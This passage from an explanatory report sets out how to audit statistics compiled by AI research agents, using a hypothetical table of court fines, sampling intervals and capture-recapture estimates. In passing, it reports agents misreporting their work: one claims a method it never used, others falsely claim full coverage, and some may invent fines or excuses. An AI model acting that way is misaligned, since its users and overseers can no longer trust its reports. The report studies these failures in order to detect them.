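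Agents also made a few errors of their own while revising papers. Recalculation found nearly all of these, but a program that searched the stored results for matching values missed most. AI reviewers were a weak barrier to publication. They quoted planted wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews but lowered the paper's score by at most about three points out of 100. A user who has a model grade a table should therefore read its comments as well as the grade.

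Recalculation can't show whether the code measures the right thing. Nguyen and Bagci give the example of code that counts 14 data series when the sentence refers to 12 distinct ones. The number passes because it matches the code. Similarly, recounting the rows in a table of court decisions would reproduce a total inflated by duplicates.

### If models write down less of their reasoning

A model can reach a decision without writing out its reasoning, and then the trace contains only its actions. None of these experiments tested how much worse auditors do when the written reasoning is removed from the traces.

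Many of the checks described so far need only the agent's actions. Smyth and colleagues exposed false claims of full coverage by comparing the files an agent had opened with the full list of files. Similarly, an auditor of court fines can see which rulings the agent opened, whether the tool returned the full text, and which filter the agent's code applied.

The log doesn't show why an agent rejected a ruling after reading it, unless the agent wrote down its reason. It may have classed a costs order as outside the definition, or it may have overlooked the last page. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. The user can ask the agent to list the rulings it rejected, with a reason for each. The agent could make up those reasons afterwards, but an auditor can at least compare them with the rulings.

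### AI and human checkers compared

The strongest argument for AI checkers is cost. Building the DeepFact test took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. The team's checking agent cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 and agreed with the final labels 83.4% of the time. At that price, checking a 400-row table would cost $464. Having the agent check ten claims at once would reduce this to $84, but doing so lowered its accuracy to 76.3%. The agent had helped revise the labels it was scored against, so both accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

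An automated check on every row is therefore affordable, while few users could pay specialists for more than 160 hours. But some automated checkers are much better than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the share of planted errors a system caught in machine learning papers ranged from under 3% to 81%. Before relying on a checker, a user could plant a few wrong fines in a copy of the table and see whether the checker finds them.

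Human checking is a less reliable standard than it may seem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes trials in which 203 human peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors and 522 others found an average of 2.6 out of nine. It also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a person agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the person.

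The example closest to a compiled statistic is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which GPT agents collected results from studies of people working with AI. An auditing agent running on a Claude model compared the extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes from 30 papers with the originals and found no errors. Even if the auditor missed nothing, a sample of 30 can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that up to about 10% of the papers contain errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 30 papers themselves at each stage, but they call this a sanity check because nobody independent took part.

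Human checkers are valuable partly because they are less likely to make the same errors as a model. They lose some of that independence if they read the AI's verdict first. In DeepFact, the specialists recorded their own judgments before they saw an agent's, but the agent's judgment still sometimes misled them. Human checkers can also influence each other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

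The evidence favours using both automated checks and human review. Programs can recalculate the totals, and an AI checker can open the source for every row. People can then decide what counts as a fine, examine the rows on which the checkers disagree, and review some of the rows that every checker accepted, since these may contain errors that all the checkers missed.

A person also has to answer for the published figure, because an AI checker can't. Someone who signs off without checking the work adds no protection, as the Butler Snow lawyers showed. Whoever answers for a published average fine should at least have opened some of the rulings behind it.

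## An audit of a compiled dataset, step by step

Suppose a research agent reports that in 2025 American courts issued 400 decisions about citations invented by AI, with an average fine of $5,000. The table behind these figures is the hypothetical one used earlier, but the auditor doesn't know how many rows are false or how many decisions are missing. Every decision in the example again imposed a fine, which keeps the average simple.

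The audit has six steps. The cheap ones come first, because any of them can show that the figure isn't worth checking further.

### 1. Write down the target quantity

The auditor first defines the figure in writing. Here it covers 2025 decisions in which an American court found or implied that a filing cited a case invented by AI. Each decision gets one row. A fine means money payable to the court and excludes the other side's legal costs.

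Next, the auditor compares each column with this definition. If the agent entered the date of the faulty brief instead of the date of the ruling, some decisions are in the wrong year. If the "penalty" column includes legal costs, its average isn't the average fine, even if every row is accurate. The auditor then has to relabel the figure or go back to the rulings for the fines alone.

Anyone who compares two lists also has to align their definitions. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared two lists of people killed by American law enforcement in 2015, one compiled by The Guardian from news reports and the other by the government from death certificates. The Guardian's definition was broader, so the researchers first removed cases such as those in which an officer accidentally shot a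 colleague.

### 2. Get the rows, sources, exclusions and search log

The auditor needs every row, each with a docket number, a link to the ruling and the passage that states the fine. The agent should also supply its searches, its code, and a list of the decisions it rejected, with the reasons. If the agent can't supply the rows, nobody can check the total, so the audit ends here and the user shouldn't publish the figure.

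The code matters because an agent may describe a method it didn't use. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, describes an agent that had to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a group of sources held. The instructions required an estimate based on the overlap between the sources. The agent named that method but only scaled up the results from about thirty documents per source. It had already downloaded the data needed to measure the overlap but never used it.

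An accurate log helps only if somebody reads it. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model partway through an analysis. The agent substituted another version and recorded the change correctly, but the substitution changed what the set of simulations represented.

### 3. Recalculate the figure and remove duplicates

The auditor loads the table into a program, confirms that all 400 rows arrived, and recalculates the count and average. The program also finds 12 rows that repeat the court, docket number and date of an earlier row. Removing them lowers the count to 388. The auditor checks rows with similar party names by hand, since one ruling can appear under two identifiers.

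Writing new code is a better check than rerunning the agent's. In an experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe, an agent calculated the water balance of large river basins but did not weight grid cells by how much of each was land. The result was within a few per cent of the right one and looked fine on a chart. Rerunning the agent's code would have given the same wrong result.

### 4. Check 60 random rows

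A program draws 60 of the 400 rows at random. The 12 duplicates remain eligible, so the result describes the table as the agent delivered it. For each row drawn, the auditor looks up the case in the court's records (the existence check) and reads the ruling to see whether the judge ordered the amount listed (the support check). The auditor also decides whether the decision fits the definition.

Suppose six rows fail. Three cite cases that no court has a record of, two are duplicates, and one is a decision from 2024. The estimated error rate is 6/60, or 10%. For the uncertainty, the auditor can use the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share of bad rows in the sample, *n* is the number of rows checked, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

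(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives an error rate of 4.7% to 20.1%, or about 19 to 81 bad rows in the whole table. The best estimate is 360 genuine rows, with a range of 319 to 381. Checking 240 rows would narrow the error-rate range to about 7–14%, but would take four times the work.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when there are few errors. With two bad rows in 60, it gives a range of −1% to 8%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 1% to 11%. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes methods that can produce impossible values as inferior. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that how often the familiar interval contains the true rate varies erratically,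 and it recommends Wilson's interval for small samples.

A sample with no bad rows doesn't prove that the table is clean. If a share *p* of the rows is bad, the chance that 60 random rows are all good is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so an error rate of nearly 5%, or about 20 of the 400 rows, is still plausible. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* checks without a failure. The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 6%.

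The same rule applies to the amounts. If the fines are right in all 57 sampled rows that lead to a real ruling, up to about 5% of the fines in such rows across the dataset could still be wrong. One wrong digit in a large fine can noticeably change the average, so the auditor should also check the ten largest fines. Those ten aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't be counted in the error rate.

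Bad rows can also help the auditor find others. If all three invented cases came from the same legal blog, the auditor should check every other row from that blog.

### 5. Estimate how many decisions are missing

Checking the agent's rows can't reveal decisions the agent missed. To find those, the auditor needs a second search by someone who uses different sources and hasn't seen the agent's list. Suppose this search finds 250 decisions, and the searcher confirms all of them in court records. Matching them by docket number shows that 180 are in the agent's table and 70 aren't.

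The agent therefore found 180 of 250 decisions that somebody else had collected, or 72%. If those 250 are typical of all the decisions, the agent also found about 72% of the whole population. Its table has about 360 genuine decisions, so the population is about 360/0.72 = 500. In general, if *N* is the size of the population, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of genuine records in the two lists, and *m* is the number in both, then

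*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 360 × 250 / 180 = 500

This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Medical researchers also use it to estimate how complete a literature search is, for example in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*.

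| | In the second search | Not in the second search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's table | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Not in the agent's table | 70 | 70 (estimated) | 140 |
| **Total** | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The 500 is uncertain because both the 360 and the 72% come from samples. Their combined sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 440 to 560.

Feldman and colleagues estimated the total number of police killings in the same way. They found 487 deaths in both lists, 599 only in the newspaper's and 36 only in the government's. The estimate for deaths in neither list is 599 × 36 / 487, or about 44, which brings the total to 1,166. The newspaper's list included 93% of that total and the government's only 45%.

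The auditor has to use only the 360 genuine rows in the formula, because using all 400 would raise the estimate to 556. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that when one list is complete and correct, false rows in the other inflate the estimate by a factor of exactly 1 divided by precision. Missed matches also inflate it. If the auditor overlooked 18 of the 180 matches because the case names differed, the estimate would again be 556.

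### When both searches miss the same decisions

The formula works if being in one list doesn't make a decision more or less likely to be in the other. Two web searches probably break this condition, because both tend to find the cases that made the news. Suppose half of the 500 decisions are prominent and half are obscure:

| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 250 | 250 | 500 |
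| Found by the agent | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Found by the second search | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Found by both | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 250 | 250 | 417 |

The estimate is right for each group, but pooling the groups makes it 83 decisions too low. The second search found mostly prominent decisions, and the agent had already found nearly all of those. Because the agent had found 216 of the 250 decisions in the second search, it appears to have found 86% of the population, but it actually found 72%.

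To see this in general, let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the chances that the agent and the second search find decision *i*, with averages *ā* and *b̄*. The expected sizes of the lists are *Nā* and *Nb̄*. If the searches don't influence each other, the expected overlap is the sum of all the products *aᵢbᵢ*, which equals *N*(*āb̄* + cov(*a*, *b*)). The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive when decisions that are easy for one search are also easy for the other. Putting these into the formula gives

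estimate ≈ *N* / (1 + cov(*a*, *b*) / (*ā* × *b̄*))

In the example, *ā* is 0.72, *b̄* is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.072, so the estimate is 500/1.2, or 417.

Real lists often have this problem. Lum and Ball (2015) write in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that lists of killings tend to emphasise well-known victims and daytime killings in towns, where bystanders can report them. HRDAG, a group of human rights statisticians, reports in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that its analyses typically find substantial positive dependence, meaning that a killing on one list is more likely than average to be on another.

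Dependence between two lists can also make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an attempt to count the citations in a document from two lists, one of citations by label and one of citations by name. A writer needs only one of the two, so the lists overlapped little, which inflated the estimate. An auditor would also get too high an estimate by comparing an agent's search of mostly federal courts with a second search of mostly state courts.

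The covariance is zero if the second search has the same chance of finding every decision, even if the agent strongly favoured prominent cases. To achieve this, the auditor could draw ten weeks of 2025 at random and look for every relevant decision from those weeks in the courts' own records. With 500 decisions in the year, those weeks would contain about 96. This works only if the search within each week is thorough, but some small courts don't put their rulings online.

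A third list can also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that researchers can't measure the dependence between two sources without another one, and recommends using at least three. The added source should miss records for different reasons than the others do. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and checked the estimates against a complete ledger. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. With only those two, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 usable runs, and the estimate averaged 54 actions too low, when the true count ranged from 316 to 353. When Theodoro added a record of the traces the actions had left in the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs.

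A problem in the logs may not be visible in the results. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost some kinds of action 20% more often than the rest. The share of intervals that contained the true count fell to 19%, but the intervals were hardly wider than before.

If there is no third source, the auditor can at least test how much the estimate would change if the two searches were dependent. Theodoro expresses dependence as an odds ratio, which multiplies the estimated number of decisions that neither search found. A ratio of 2 raises that number from 70 to 140 and the estimated population to 570. Feldman and colleagues based a similar test on the strongest dependence Lum and Ball had reported, which came from lists of killings in Syria. The auditor has to choose the ratio, and 2 may be too low. In the prominence example, the true ratio is about 4.7.

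### Cheaper tests for missing decisions

An auditor without time for a second search can check whether the table includes decisions they already know. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a review of ecological research, checked its search against a list of 30 important articles and found 29, which it reports as 96.7% comprehensiveness (Wilson interval 83% to 99%). The reviewers had adjusted their search terms until the search found these articles, so it probably found a smaller share of the rest of the literature. Articles that experts remember are also likely to be prominent ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a search was good, although a low score can expose a bad one.

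An auditor can also sample the decisions the agent rejected. If the agent's log lists 1,000 rejected decisions and four of 100 random ones turn out to qualify, the agent wrongly rejected about 40. This estimate doesn't include decisions that never appeared in the agent's search results.

### 6. Compare the table with outside figures

The last step is to sort the rows by month, court and source and look for gaps. Suppose 330 of the 388 rows, or 85%, are federal decisions. In June 2026, 68% of the American cases in Charlotin's database were federal. If that share also applies to 2025 and the agent found all the federal decisions, there should be about 155 state decisions instead of 58. The agent may have searched state courts only briefly. If the table has hardly any rows after October, the agent may have stopped early, or court databases may add decisions late.

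If the agent missed 28% of the decisions in every month and every court, the proportions would look normal, so this comparison wouldn't reveal the problem. An outside list also can't serve as a check if the agent used it to build the table.

An official total can be less complete than the agent's. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared its count of killings by police with the FBI's and concluded that each included only about half of the expected number of deaths. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group argues that half is probably too high, because the estimate relied on the two lists being independent, and they weren't.

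### Correct the figure or withdraw it

The auditor can now replace the agent's count of 400 with an estimate of about 500. As shown earlier, deleting the false rows without adding the missing decisions would make the count less accurate.

The second search can also help correct the average. Suppose the 70 decisions that only the second search found have a mean fine of $2,000. If they are typical of everything the agent missed, the earlier formula for partial coverage gives a corrected average of $4,160. Decisions that neither search found may be even more obscure and have smaller fines, so the true average could be lower.

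The corrected statement might read, "American courts issued about 500 such decisions in 2025 (95% interval roughly 440 to 560), with an average fine of about $4,200. We estimated both figures from two searches that together found about 430 decisions." It should also include a warning that the count may be too low if both searches missed the same small courts.

The user should withdraw a figure rather than correct it if the agent can't supply the rows, if a column measures the wrong thing and nobody can fix it, or if reasonable assumptions about the missing decisions lead to very different answers. How accurate a figure needs to be depends on its use. For example, the sample in step 4 is already good evidence that courts issued more than 300 such decisions.

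### What each step catches and how long it takes

The times below are rough estimates for one person. The people who filled in tables for the WideSearch benchmark needed about three minutes per web page. Adding two minutes to check a ruling gives five minutes per decision.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the target | Proxy substitution that is visible in the column definitions | Wrong contents under a correct heading | 1 hour |
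| 2. Get rows and log | Totals without data, undisclosed changes, searches that stopped early | Decisions that no search returned | 1–2 hours |
| 3. Recalculate | Wrong arithmetic, most duplicates | Fabricated rows, wrong fines | 1 hour |
| 4. Check 60 rows | Fabricated and out-of-scope rows, wrong fines, costs listed as fines | Rare errors, all missing decisions | 5 hours |
| 5. Search again | Missing decisions | Decisions that both searches tend to miss | About 20 hours for 250 decisions, 8 for 100 |
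| 6. Compare with outside figures | Silent sampling that left out a court, period or source | Gaps spread evenly over the table | 1–2 hours |

The full audit takes about 30 hours, compared with about 42 to read all 500 decisions. Most of the 30 hours goes into the second search, and a smaller search that finds 100 decisions would cut the total to about 18. If 72 of those 100 were in the agent's table, the estimate would still be 500 decisions, but the uncertainty in the 72% alone would give a range of about 450 to 575. An AI checker could do much of step 4, with a person reviewing some of its verdicts.

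### What the audit borrows from other fields

The audit borrows from bibliometrics the practices of reporting error rates with a stated denominator, matching records against registries automatically, and comparing databases by year and type. It borrows from legal practice the use of docket numbers, the checking of the ruling itself, and the rule that a named person is responsible for the result. Butler Snow's review of its other filings is a model for widening the search after finding a first invented case.

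Neither field has a routine for testing whether a column measures what the user asked for. A citation checker can confirm that a ruling contains "$28,000" without checking whether that amount is a fine. Research agents can also provide a log of the searches behind a list, which neither field usually has. Comparing databases shows which records one of them lacks, but the method for estimating what all of them lack comes from ecology, epidemiology and human rights statistics.

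### Output that is easier to audit

Agents could make such an audit much easier by recording the evidence for each figure as they work. Rasheed and colleagues propose a benchmark for this, the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. An agent counts as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use only the output, the cited sources, and a record of how each claim follows from the evidence. The agent fails if they have to repeat the work or piece together the reasoning from logs.

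That record is a graph, a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each source comes with an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Each link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source supports the claim. The standard has four measures:

| Measure | Definition | In the court table |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source / all claims | Rows that lead to a ruling |
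| Provenance soundness | Citations whose support score is above a set threshold / all citations | Links to rulings that state that fine |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the agent reports / all such conflicts | A news story gives $10,000, the ruling gives $5,000, and the agent mentions both |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Five minutes per row |

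None of these measures detects missing records. In the sample of 60 rows, 57 lead to a real ruling and all 57 fines are right, so coverage would be 95% and soundness 100%, even though the table lacks more than a quarter of the decisions. The duplicates and the 2024 decision would also pass. For compiled data, the standard would need a fifth measure, such as the share of records from a random second search that the agent also found.

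Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a constructed example about language models, in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1.0 once the agent records its reasoning. They don't report scores for agents in actual use.

Data publishers could help with audits. Kuznetsov and colleagues want datasets to include machine-readable instructions for use, a history of changes and a statement of what the data can validly be compared with. The publisher of a database of court decisions, for example, could note that its money column mixes fines and costs. Such information is rare. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8% of which discussed how far the data could be generalised.

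The main objection to detailed records is that building a graph takes computing time and checking every link while the agent works delays the report. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, and that a short delay saves hours of investigation later. They also cite systems in which graph-based memory lowered costs.

That reply is only partly convincing. The cited systems used graphs to solve tasks, so their savings don't show what an audit would cost. A program can confirm within milliseconds that a row links to a source, but a person or model still has to read the ruling to find out whether it supports the fine. An excerpt supplied by the agent isn't enough, because an agent that invents a fine can also invent the excerpt.

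A table of court decisions doesn't need a full graph if the agent adds columns for the docket number, the link, the sentence that states the fine and the search that found the decision, plus a second sheet for rejected decisions. The agent has each ruling open when it fills in the row, so copying one more sentence takes almost no extra work. If this cut the checking time from five minutes per row to two, the sample of 60 would take two hours instead of five, though the second search would take as long as before.
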